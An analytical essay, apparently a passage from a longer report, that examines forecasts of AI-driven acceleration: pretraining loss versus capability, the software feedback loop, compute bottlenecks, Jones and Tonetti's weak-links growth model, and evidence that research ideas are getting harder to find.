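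A bigger reason for caution is that loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own loss curve, which also falls over time. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on the article, gives Kaplan's comparison of loss with Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index:

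| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, yet they differ by 22 points in capability. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but is 12 points less capable. So AI kept improving from 2023 to 2025 even though the line was nearly flat, and the steep line since then probably exaggerates how much progress has sped up. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* tries to measure the progress that doesn't show up in loss. Among models that anyone can download, capability at a given loss rose about half as fast as capability at the frontier (52%, range 35% to 75%).

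The loss figures are more informative about the shortage of text. After a flat period, loss fell faster than it had in years, in the same year by which Epoch AI had once expected the best text to run out. The flat period was therefore a delay, although in 2025 someone could reasonably have concluded from this curve that pretraining had hit a ceiling because the good text was gone. OpenAI has not revealed how much of the later fall came from new data, more computing or better algorithms, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a shortage of text still holds the company back a little.

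According to Pachocki, AI could conceivably produce many rapid advances in pretraining algorithms as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics. Pachocki concedes that pretraining research relies more on experiments. A mathematician can check a proof with very little hardware, but a researcher with a new training method usually has to train a model to find out whether it works.

### The software feedback loop

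A software feedback loop could occur at a company whose AI can do all the work of its human researchers, even if the company can't get any more chips. The company would run thousands of AI researchers on the chips it has. If they found an algorithm that does the same work with half the computing, the company could run twice as many of them, or the same number of more capable ones, to look for the next improvement.

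Researchers find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on a number usually called *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates because each round adds more research capacity than the next round needs to keep the same speed. If *r* is below 1, progress slows because ideas get harder to find faster than the number of researchers grows.

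To see why, let R be all the research done so far and A the efficiency of the software, so that A = R^r. With a fixed number of chips, the amount of research done each day is proportional to A. Some algebra then shows that every time the software doubles in efficiency, its growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(1 − 1/r). If the first doubling takes a year, the next ones go like this:

| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
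|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | takes 26% longer | 35 years |
| 1 | takes the same time | 10 years |
| 1.5 | takes 21% less time | 4.4 years |

Forethought thinks the returns are comfortably high enough for progress to accelerate, provided a lack of computing power doesn't prevent it. The NanoGPT speedrun also suggests high returns. In July, METR (2026) estimated from interviews with two leading contributors that making training 1% faster takes about 16 hours of human work, and it found no clear sign that this number had risen over time. At that rate, the whole 33-fold gain would have taken about 350 successive 1% improvements, or 5,600 hours. If the rate held, doubling the total hours would bring another 33-fold gain, which is five doublings of efficiency.

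METR calls its estimates highly uncertain and was surprised that the cost had not gone up. The model in the speedrun is also tiny by current standards, with 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). In an earlier note, METR (2026) warns that training a model with more than 100 billion parameters probably raises different problems, and that the speedrun's records leave out the ideas that failed. The most important difference for the feedback loop is that a speedrun entrant can test an idea in two minutes, while a convincing test at a leading company can take millions of dollars' worth of computing.

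Past data on r have another weakness. AI companies' stocks of chips grew along with their research staff, so some of the progress that seems to come from more researchers really came from more experiments. Suppose research depends equally on computing and thinking, with an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. Then doubling the thinking alone raises effective research effort by only 41%. An r measured over years when both inputs doubled together would have to be above 2 for the loop to accelerate on a fixed stock of chips.

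The loop also depends on AI doing nearly all of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) models AI research as a set of tasks that cannot easily replace one another, some of which only people can do. In this model, better technology has two separate effects. It lets the same chips do more of the work AI can already do, and it shrinks the set of tasks that still need people. Greater efficiency alone only adds more work on the tasks AI has already taken over. The model leaves out the chips researchers need for experiments, which may be harder to do without than the people.

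### How much a fixed stock of chips holds research back

The compute bottleneck objection is that unlimited thinking cannot make up for a limited number of experiments. The laboratory formula, which combines experiments with thinking, applies here too, with computing power in place of experiments and the speed of software progress as the output. If ρ is negative and the stock of chips stays fixed, that speed cannot exceed a^(1/ρ) times today's, where a is the weight of computing. With equal weights (a = 0.5) and ρ = −0.2, the limit is 0.5^(−5) = 32, so no number of AI researchers, however clever, could make software improve more than 32 times as fast as it does now. This is the cap of about 30 that Forethought discusses.

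The cap moves enormously with small changes in ρ, and so does the amount of thinking it takes to get near it:

| ρ | Highest possible speed of progress | Thinking needed to reach half that speed |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times today's | today's amount |
| −0.5 | 4 times | 6 times today's |
| −0.4 | 5.7 times | 17 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times | 14,000 times |
| −0.15 | 102 times | 2.5 million times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times | 280 billion times |
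| 0 | no limit | no limit |

If ρ is −0.4, a company would notice the bottleneck almost as soon as it automated its research, but if ρ is −0.2, it could increase its number of researchers a thousandfold before the cap had much effect.

A cap of 32 still allows a very large speed-up. If software efficiency triples every year at today's speed, a 100,000-fold improvement would take about ten and a half years at that speed and about four months at 32 times that speed. It would actually take longer, because the speed-up only approaches 32 and later improvements are harder to find. With a fixed stock of chips, that growing difficulty would eventually slow progress again, but each new shipment of chips would raise the cap in proportion.

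The cap depends just as much on the weight a, which gets less attention. At ρ = −0.2, a computing weight of 0.3 raises the cap to about 410, and a weight of 0.7 lowers it to 6. Forethought uses 0.5 for convenience. If a company spends its research money efficiently, the weight equals the share that now goes to computing, so companies could estimate it from their own accounts.

Epoch AI argued for a low cap in a blog post that Forethought quotes. It reasoned that experiments and insight probably complement each other in AI research because inputs do so in much of the economy. It said it knew of no good estimate for AI research itself, and used the figure for American manufacturing (ρ of about −0.4) as an example. With that figure, it expected a software-driven acceleration to fade before efficiency had risen tenfold. Forethought could not reproduce this exact result, but its own calculation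 with the same ρ gives a top speed of about 6 times today's, which would also rule out a rapid takeoff.

Forethought gives several reasons to doubt that factories are a good guide to AI research. Economists usually estimate ρ from situations in which the ratio of labor to capital varies about twofold, whereas automated research could raise it by a factor of thousands or millions. They also measure the effect of adding workers, but automated researchers would be smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Eight AI researchers surveyed for another study guessed, at the median, that progress would be 6 times as fast if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one. That matches the manufacturing cap, even though it assumes improvement only within the human range. Eight guesses are not much evidence, but they suggest that people in the field would find a cap of 6 odd.

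Inputs replace each other more easily in the long run. A factory that suddenly hires twice as many workers may have nowhere to put them, but over the years its owners can rearrange production to use them. The economist Charles Jones suggested this explanation in 2003. Forethought thinks AI researchers could reorganize their own work in days or weeks by running smaller experiments, stopping unpromising ones early, or turning to improvements that need little computing, such as better tools for existing models. A company needs only one of these routes to work. This is a fair objection to using short-run estimates from manufacturing, but it is unclear how much these routes could speed up AI progress before they too ran out.

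When an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, researchers can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips, so the number of experiments they can run grows during the feedback loop. A skeptic can answer that researchers learn most from experiments almost as large as the biggest training runs, and that they can't run any more of those. Forethought replies that the largest runs grew much faster than the world's supply of chips over the previous decade, so the world could run fewer of these experiments, yet algorithms kept improving.

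That reply counters the claim that progress requires a constant number of very large experiments, but it is weaker against the milder claim that more of them would have made progress faster. The limit on large experiments may also have eased recently. According to IT之家's report on Kaplan's article, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 1e26 operations to train, under a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4 in 2025. A company whose stock of chips grows faster than its training runs can do more experiments near the size of its real models. Some of this year's progress may have come from these additional experiments rather than from better use of a fixed number.

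### Why the estimates disagree

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the one direct attempt to measure the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers (σ) at leading AI companies. They inferred it from how strongly a company shifts toward computing when computing becomes cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Their results also depend on what counts as an experiment. In their main model, computing and researchers are strong substitutes, with σ above 1 and therefore no cap.

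They then accounted for the growing amount of computing that a frontier-scale experiment needs each year, which means it takes many more chips even if each chip is cheaper. In this version σ was about zero, so companies hardly changed their number of large experiments per researcher when the relative price changed. As σ approaches zero, ρ goes to minus infinity and the cap falls to 1, so unlimited thinking would not speed up progress at all.

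Both extremes are hard to take literally. A cap of 1 would mean that better ideas and fewer wasted experiments are worth nothing, but AI companies seem to believe otherwise, since they hire researchers. Whitfill and Wu's main model ignores the growing amount of computing needed to test ideas at realistic scale. They also had to piece together figures for research computing and wages, and they say that the lack of good data limits their results. Other economists simply assume a value for the elasticity between computing and scientists. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) sets it to 1 in its main model, and Forethought's original report on the feedback loop made the equivalent assumption, ρ = 0. This assumption rules out a cap from the start.

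Forethought's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. It gives a 10–40% chance that the feedback loop will raise effective training compute (the computing used for training, multiplied by software efficiency) at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. The company-level evidence is too contradictory to narrow the range for ρ much, but it makes a value well below −0.2 harder to dismiss than Forethought suggests.

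In its small-scale July test, METR gave six AI models the speedrun's 78th record and let each spend up to about $10,000 on improving it. Experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs. If the weight of computing were 0.8, the cap at ρ = −0.2 would be only about 3. But METR gave the agents constant access to 32 advanced chips and thinks they used them wastefully, so computing would probably have a smaller share in a better setup. The agents also achieved little. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster, and the gains of two older models disappeared when METR checked them again. Newer models have since overtaken all six.

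The best evidence from inside a leading company is METR's study of Anthropic, which estimates a 1.9-fold speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the detailed analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. Something other than automated research could also have caused the speed-up. In a recent entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running series of posts, nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's progress sped up by about as much a year later, so Anthropic may simply have been late in getting the same benefit.

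Even if automated research caused most of Anthropic's speed-up, a factor of 1.9 is too small to estimate ρ from. With ten times as much thinking and no extra chips, the formula gives a factor of 1.8 at ρ = −1 and 3.2 at ρ = 0. METR's margin of error, roughly 1.3 to 3, covers nearly all of that range, and Anthropic was also adding chips. A sustained tenfold speed-up on a nearly constant stock of chips would be much more informative, because it would rule out the manufacturing figure at equal weights.

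## Economic growth when some tasks still need people

Even if AI researchers find a way around their shortage of chips, AI research is a tiny part of the economy, and much of the rest still needs people. A nursing home with a perfect medical AI still needs someone to sit with a confused patient at night. The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti used more than seventy years of American data to estimate how much tasks like this hold back growth. They conclude that AI could make growth explode, but probably only after several decades. This conclusion depends on a few numbers that are very hard to measure.

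### Weak links

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded because cold weather had made its rubber seals, called O-rings, too brittle to work. The accident partly inspired the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). In this theory, the weakest link in a process limits the whole, however good the other parts are.

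Computers are the best historical example. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but people have not become 100 million times as productive. Jones points out that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. The share of American business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Economists would expect such a fall if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1. Computing became so cheap that businesses used far more of it while spending a smaller share of their money on it, and a larger share went to whatever was still scarce.

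Scarce skills can become more valuable in the same way. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Since then, both the number of radiologists and their pay have risen. Jones explains that reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, so a machine that does this part well can make the rest more valuable. Uber drivers may not benefit similarly, because AI can take over their whole job.

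In Jones and Tonetti's model, one task is a poor substitute for another, but machines and workers are perfect substitutes within a task. A farmer can't make up for unplanted seed by tilling the soil more thoroughly, but can till it with either laborers or a tractor. Firms use workers or machines for each task, whichever is cheaper, and automation means switching a task from workers to machines.

The March 2026 draft of Jones and Tonetti's paper sets the elasticity between tasks at 0.3. A review of many studies of capital and labor argues for an average elasticity of 0.3 between the two, and more recent papers give 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits on the elasticity between tasks, because firms in those studies could respond to higher wages by automating more tasks. This makes capital and labor look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are. It is a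 good argument for a low elasticity in ordinary times, but, as with AI research, nobody has observed an economy in which the supply of machine work grew a thousandfold.

### What perfect machines would add

Suppose AI could do certain tasks in unlimited amounts. To find out how much richer this would make a country, divide all tasks into those that AI takes over (F) and the rest (H). The formula for the laboratory works here too:

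Y^ρ = aF^ρ + bH^ρ, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, and a and b are the weights of the two groups. In competitive markets, the F tasks account for a share s = aF^ρ/Y^ρ of all costs, and the other tasks account for 1 − s = bH^ρ/Y^ρ. If σ is below 1, F^ρ shrinks to zero as F grows without limit, which leaves only the other tasks:

(new Y)^ρ = bH^ρ = (1 − s) × (old Y)^ρ

Raising both sides to the power 1/ρ gives the gain:

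new Y / old Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The formula is useful because statisticians can measure s, at least roughly. Here is the gain for three sets of tasks, with output before the change equal to 1:

| Tasks that AI does infinitely well | Share of costs, s | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work | one third | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
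| Nearly everything | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Unlimited free software would make Americans about 1% richer if σ is 0.3 and 2% richer if it is 0.5. Unlimited free cognitive work would have a larger effect. Jones and Tonetti assume that half of labor's share of GDP, which is about two thirds, pays for work that someone could do remotely on a computer. They report that making this work unlimited and free would raise output by 18% if σ is 0.3, though their formula gives 19%. If σ is 0.75, output would more than triple. The uncertainty about σ therefore matters more than the exact share of work that is cognitive.

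Conversable Economist reports that Jones's summer article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* also gives a gain of 19%, but for automating half of all inputs instead of one third. The formula gives this result at σ = 0.2. At this lower elasticity, perfect cognitive work would add only 11%.

The formula keeps the amount of other work fixed, which assumes that people whose jobs AI takes over do not move into other work. If all cognitive workers instead moved into physical jobs and did them as well as the people already there, output at σ = 0.3 would rise by about 48% rather than 19%. In the 95% case, if people did all of the remaining 5% of the work and everyone moved into it, output would rise almost 50-fold rather than 3.6-fold. Many programmers would make poor electricians, so the real gain should lie somewhere in between. The low figures in the table therefore depend on workers not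 changing jobs as well as on weak links. In the simulations of future growth, workers can change jobs.

Even a 19% gain spread over ten years would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to growth, almost doubling the usual American rate for that decade. Two forecasts from 2024 that Jones and Tonetti cite are much lower. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* suggested that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, or less than 1% in total. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices of data and got 0.7 points a year, about 7% in total. Both forecasts cover a single decade, and neither assumes that AI will do cognitive work perfectly.

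### How much past growth came from automation

To estimate how fast machines take over tasks, Jones and Tonetti first studied past growth in total factor productivity, which is the part of output growth that more workers and machines cannot explain. Total factor productivity grew by 1.2% a year in American private business between 1950 and 2023.

In their model, this growth has two sources. One is a baseline, which includes people getting better at their tasks and improvements such as better products. The other is the extra speed at which machines improve, which helps only in the tasks that machines do, so it counts in proportion to the share of income that goes to capital:

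productivity growth = baseline + capital's share × (machines' rate of improvement − people's)

For American business since 1950, the numbers are roughly

1.2% = −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%

A measure close to output per worker grew by 2.3% a year, partly because automation let workers concentrate on fewer tasks. In the model, this effect equals the automation rate divided by 1 − σ. Machines took over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, so the effect was 1.7/0.7, or 2.4% a year. Subtracting that from 2.3% leaves a baseline of about −0.1%, which means people hardly got better at individual tasks. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

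This is less harsh than it may sound, because the official figures already take out the effects of better education. Jones and Tonetti guess that a college graduate today, working without a computer, would not be much better than a 1950 graduate at writing an essay or inverting a matrix.

Automating a task adds nothing to productivity at first, because a firm switches when the machine and the worker cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine improves. To measure it, Jones and Tonetti imagined that firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while the machines already in use kept improving at the historical rate. Productivity growth would have been at least 87% lower. Better machines would only have made the already automated tasks cheaper. Capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing by 2023, instead of reaching 42%, so further improvements in machines would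 have had almost no effect on the economy.

The effect is smaller in single industries, partly because most of the industry data start later. Stopping automation in 1987 would have removed about half of later productivity growth in retail and software, 57% in car making and 20% in the computer industry. In agriculture, stopping it in 1950 would have removed 28%.

The automation rate is the most doubtful number here. No statistical office records which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 or more essential tasks for each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one in different years. According to its answers, machines did a third of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti call this use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results and say they plan to improve it. Their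 slides from that month mention Google's Gemini as a check, but two language models that learned from much of the same text may well make the same mistakes.

A moderate error in ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate would change the conclusion. If the true rate were half the estimate, the baseline would rise from −0.1% to 1.1% a year and explain nearly all of the 1.2%. The advantage of machines over people would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1, and in software, machines would have improved more slowly than people. The 87% figure depends on the machines' advantage, so it would no longer hold.

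The share of growth that would have been lost without further automation also depends on σ. It is 57% at σ = 0.1 and 87% at 0.3. In a January talk, *Past Automation and Future AI*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) used 0.5 and got 134%, which implies that productivity would have fallen. All of these figures assume that firms tend to automate the tasks that take the most labor. That is plausible, because machines often do well at things people find hard, such as complicated arithmetic, but nobody has yet measured whether firms do this.

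### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti then used these estimates to simulate how AI could affect growth. In their model, a richer economy spends more on research. That research improves machines faster than it improves people, so firms automate more tasks, which makes the economy richer still. The same weak links hold back production and research. People get only 0.5% better at their tasks each year, a figure Jones and Tonetti chose by introspection to fit the low baseline.

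One simulation treats AI as a continuation of past automation, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth speeds up, but only to about 2.5% a year by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is just 13% higher than it would be at the old growth rate.

The other simulation assumes that AI breaks with the past and that machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in computer manufacturing, which is 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. If machines can eventually do every task, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. No real economy could have infinite income, so the result means that growth keeps speeding up until something outside the model, such as a shortage of energy or materials, stops it.

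The date of 2060 depends on when the simulation starts. It begins in 2020 with growth already at 4.2% a year, much faster than the American economy has been growing. In the simulation, growth takes almost forty years to explode after machines everywhere begin to improve as fast as computers have. If they began today, the explosion would come in the 2060s.

The authors revised the paper in May, and slides from a talk Jones gave that month show slightly faster growth in the simulation based on past patterns and much faster growth in the one based on computing:

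| Results for 2040 | Past patterns, March | Past patterns, May | Like computing, March | Like computing, May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth | 2.2% | 2.3% | 9.6% | 13.0% |
| Income, compared with the old trend | 1.03 times | 1.04 times | 2.4 times | 3.2 times |

The revisions leave the main contrast in place. Depending on how fast machines improve, by 2040 AI has either had an effect that economists would struggle to detect or more than doubled incomes. The authors think reality will probably fall somewhere between the two.

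### The last human tasks

In the very long run, growth depends on what happens to the last few tasks that people do. Jones and Tonetti consider three cases.

If machines eventually take over every task, nothing is left to slow growth, and it explodes. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde 2026), a summary of a talk the authors gave in February, estimates that income would become infinite in about two centuries if automation continues at its past pace.

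If people always have to do some tasks, assumed here to be 3% of the total, growth speeds up for a while and then falls to people's own rate of improvement, 0.5% a year, which is well below today's growth. Machines do the other 97% so cheaply that nearly all spending goes to the remaining human work. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it already helps to explain why nursing care and live music keep getting more expensive compared with television sets. Output still keeps growing, so in this case weak links lower the growth rate without capping output.

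In the authors' baseline case, people always have something left to do, but their share of tasks shrinks toward zero without ever reaching it. Here growth can either settle down or explode, depending on a number that the authors call Φ (phi). It measures how strongly progress feeds on itself, and they estimate it from current data:

Φ = (people's rate of improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / growth of total output

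Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. If Φ is below 1, growth per person settles at Φ/(1 − Φ) times the rate of population growth, which is assumed to be 1% a year. For past patterns, Φ is about (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or nearly 1. The full calculation gives 0.95, so growth slowly rises toward 19% a year. For computing, Φ is about 2, so growth explodes.

Φ is so close to 1 under past patterns that small changes in the inputs lead to completely different forecasts. In January, with σ at 0.5, Φ was 1.40, so this case also ended in explosive growth. If firms actually automated tasks at half the rate ChatGPT estimated, and everything else stayed the same, Φ would be about 0.57 and growth would settle at about 1.3% a year, lower than it is now. Confidence that growth will speed up at all therefore depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimate.

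If past patterns continue, income per person differs little among the three cases for about 75 years, because firms automate the same tasks in each case during that time. People still did 19% of tasks in 2023. If machines take over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, a rough calculation shows that people will still do about 5% of tasks in 2098. Until then, it makes no difference whether machines will ever do the last 3%. Automation is faster in the computing simulation and leaves only those last few percent within about forty years, so the income paths separate before 2060.

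Growth forecasts up to the middle of the century therefore depend on how fast automation is going, and hardly at all on whether machines will ever do every task.

### Objections

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) observes that a growth economist of ten years ago would have recognized every part of the model. For instance, new ideas in the model improve machines in general, so researchers cannot target the tasks that hold the economy back. In reality, companies have a strong incentive to target those tasks, because removing a bottleneck can be very profitable.

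But this was just as true over the last seventy years, when companies automated only about 2% of the remaining tasks a year. That rate already includes whatever they achieved by aiming at bottlenecks. The objection is stronger if AI makes research much easier to direct. Coey suspects that it will, by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments. That would change parameters that are held constant in the model.

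The model also doesn't treat AI that improves AI separately. All ideas go into one stock, whose growth depends on the output of the whole economy, so a software feedback loop could move faster than anything in the model. One possible reply is that even infinitely good software would add only 1 or 2% to output, and infinitely good cognitive work 19%, but this assumes that other tasks stay as they are. If brilliant AI researchers also designed cheap and capable robots, the set of tasks that machines can do would grow much faster than in the past. The formula for perfect machines doesn't cover this case, because it takes the set of tasks as given.

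Coey also suggests adding digital workers, meaning AI agents that companies can multiply by investing in them. In a sense the model already includes them, because it counts everything that does a task, other than people, as capital. Treating them separately would matter if companies could add AI agents faster than other machines, but the agents would still help only with the tasks they can do.

A more promising suggestion is that people and machines often do a task together. An electrician with an AI that reads wiring diagrams and spots mistakes may finish a job in half the time, even though no machine can do the whole job. The authors can split such jobs into smaller tasks for the machine and for the electrician, and they told ChatGPT to do this for partly automated work. But if AI also makes the electrician's own part quicker, for example by teaching beginners, people may improve faster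 than 0.5% a year. If some tasks always need people, this rate alone determines long-run growth. At 2%, long-run growth would be about the same as today's instead of far below it.

Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

Bayesian Investor objects that the model has a fixed list of tasks. The instructions to ChatGPT did ask only for tasks that people or machines already did in 1950 and still do today. Jones and Tonetti reply that adding tasks would not obviously help, because each new essential task is another possible weak link. They treat new technology as a new way of doing an old task, so tilling by hand, with an ox and with a satellite-guided tractor all count as tilling. They also tried a version in which new products need new tasks, and they say it made many of the same predictions. Their reply works better for the simulations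 than for the history, because if much of the work that people have invented since 1950 still needs people, machines do less of today's work than the 81% that ChatGPT reported.

A bigger disagreement is about speed. Bayesian Investor points out that the data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI could have affected them much. METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete suggest a much faster trend, which the blog expects to extend to physical work. It predicts that robots able to do general labor about as well as a typical person will arrive around 2030, whereas the simulation based on past patterns implies the 2040s or later. Once machines can do everything people can, human labor is no longer a weak link, and the elasticity between tasks stops mattering much.

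This forecast is consistent with the equations. It describes the case where machines take over every task, but much sooner, and Bayesian Investor expects that the model would then match its own forecast of explosive growth by 2040. However, for the human share of tasks to fall from 19% in 2023 to 1% in 2035, machines would have to take over more than a fifth of the remaining tasks every year. The historical rate is about 2%, and even in computer manufacturing it is only about 4%.

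Past technologies give some reason to doubt such a jump. American growth stayed near 2% a year through the spread of electricity, engines and computers, all of them general technologies. Self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years after DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held its 2005 race for driverless vehicles. The blog Bayesian Investor replies that earlier machines each learned one job, whereas AI can now apply what it learns from one task to another. The past year has made this hard to deny for work on a computer, but the evidence is thinner for physical work. The blog cites research on robot dexterity, but METR's trend comes from software tasks, which an AI can practice millions of times without handling physical objects.

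Bayesian Investor also attributes the model's slow growth almost entirely to the low elasticity, which it gives as 0.2, rather than to the slow pace of automation. That is hard to reconcile with the March draft, whose two simulations use the same elasticity. Growth explodes before 2060 in the one based on computing and barely rises in the other. Faster automation makes an enormous difference even when the elasticity is low, which helps the blog's case.

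The two sides also mean slightly different things by growth. Jones and Tonetti list helping an elderly patient with dementia through the night, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sports among the tasks that people may do for decades. Bayesian Investor concedes that people may keep some of these jobs but argues that building more factories and robots doesn't require them. That is true, and the physical output of such an economy could grow explosively. But if people spent most of their new wealth on human care, teaching and entertainment, these services would make up a growing share of GDP. Measured growth could then stay modest even as machines became vastly more productive.

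Bayesian Investor still expects weak links to limit growth after 2030, but thinks most of them will be things like energy supply rather than human labor.

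## Experiments, clinical trials and discoveries that get harder

Every forecast of fast growth depends on fast research, because machines improve only when somebody works out how to improve them. AI can now do a great deal of thinking, but researchers also spend a lot of time waiting for cells to grow or patients to get better. Evidence also suggests that each new step of progress takes more research than the last.

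### Falling research productivity

The best-known evidence comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (the Jones here is Charles Jones, who later built the model of weak links with Tonetti). Their method starts from a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If growth stays the same while the number of researchers rises, each researcher must be adding less growth than before.

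The main example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows by about 35% a year. The paper estimates the number of researchers by dividing the total research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers by the average income of male college graduates. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, although some of it paid for equipment. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while chips kept improving at the same rate. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year.

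The measured fall in semiconductor research productivity depends on which research is counted. It is 8-fold if we count only the part of each company's research that its patents link to semiconductors. For Intel alone it is about 350-fold, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that number mostly reflects the growth of one company. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop seeds and at a similar rate for treatments of cancer and heart disease. For the American economy as a whole, it has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s.

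"Harder" here means that the same percentage improvement takes more work. Percentages are the right unit for a forecast of economic growth, which is itself a percentage. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* reasonably objects, however, that treating exponential growth as normal is odd, because doubling the density of a chip that is already millions of times denser is a much larger step than the first doubling was. Measured in transistors added per researcher, productivity rose more than 160,000-fold between 1971 and 2014.

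The philosopher David Thorstad has used the 18-fold fall as one reason to doubt that AI could improve itself very rapidly, as Harris (2024) explains in *Summary*. The chip data only weakly support this doubt. Research effort grew by a little under 7% a year and chip density by 35%, so each doubling of research produced about five doublings of density. That makes *r* about 5, far above the 1 that a feedback loop needs to speed up. If the researchers were AI models running on the chips they improved, and factories could keep up, progress would accelerate even though ideas were getting harder to find.

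The figures for the whole economy look less favorable. Productivity grew by 1% or 2% a year while research effort grew by 4.3%, which puts *r* below one half. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI replied to Thorstad that growth can still accelerate in standard growth models, because a richer economy can also build more AI workers. Thorstad answered that the argument was about machines rapidly becoming far smarter than people, not about economic growth.

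Falling research productivity alone slows progress but does not cap it. Suppose chip research keeps getting harder at the same pace as between 1971 and 2014, and physics allows another improvement as large as the one in that period. That improvement would take another 43 years if the number of researchers keeps growing as it did then, about 250 years if the number stays fixed, and about 14 years if AI immediately multiplies the number by 18 and it then stays at that level. These figures assume that research speeds up in proportion to the number of researchers, which is rarely true when they have to wait for experiments.

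### Where extra intelligence stops helping

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei imagined millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He then asked what would limit them.

One limit is the speed of the physical world. Mice age at the same rate however clever the experimenter is, and many experiments cannot start until an earlier one has finished. Another limit is missing data. Particle physicists, for example, have many theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a far better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead. Laws, habits and fears are also limits, and Amodei thinks they have greatly reduced the impact of nuclear power and supersonic flight. Finally, physical laws limit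 how fast anything can travel and how many reliable transistors can fit on a square centimeter of chip.

Amodei expects AI to eventually find ways around many of these limits. It might replace an animal experiment with a test on cells, help build a bigger accelerator, or improve how hospitals run trials. Most of the limits would then only delay or slow progress, while physical laws, and probably chaos, would remain permanent limits.

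For biology, Amodei predicts 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He argues that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or changing living things. A small number of scientists make these discoveries, often the same ones repeatedly, which suggests talent matters more than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Amodei thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often with far more talent.

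This evidence is only suggestive. A scientist who makes one famous discovery usually gets a better laboratory and more money, which make a second discovery more likely regardless of talent. CRISPR also looks like an obvious opportunity only in hindsight, and nobody has counted the odd findings about bacteria that led to nothing useful.

Amodei is very skeptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, but is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. These views are consistent if experiments take a minimum amount of time but scientists can run many of them in parallel. If a new treatment needs eight six-month rounds of experiments, each depending on the one before, one laboratory needs four years to develop it. A thousand laboratories, each working on a different treatment, could develop a thousand treatments in the same four years.

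### How much of research AI can do

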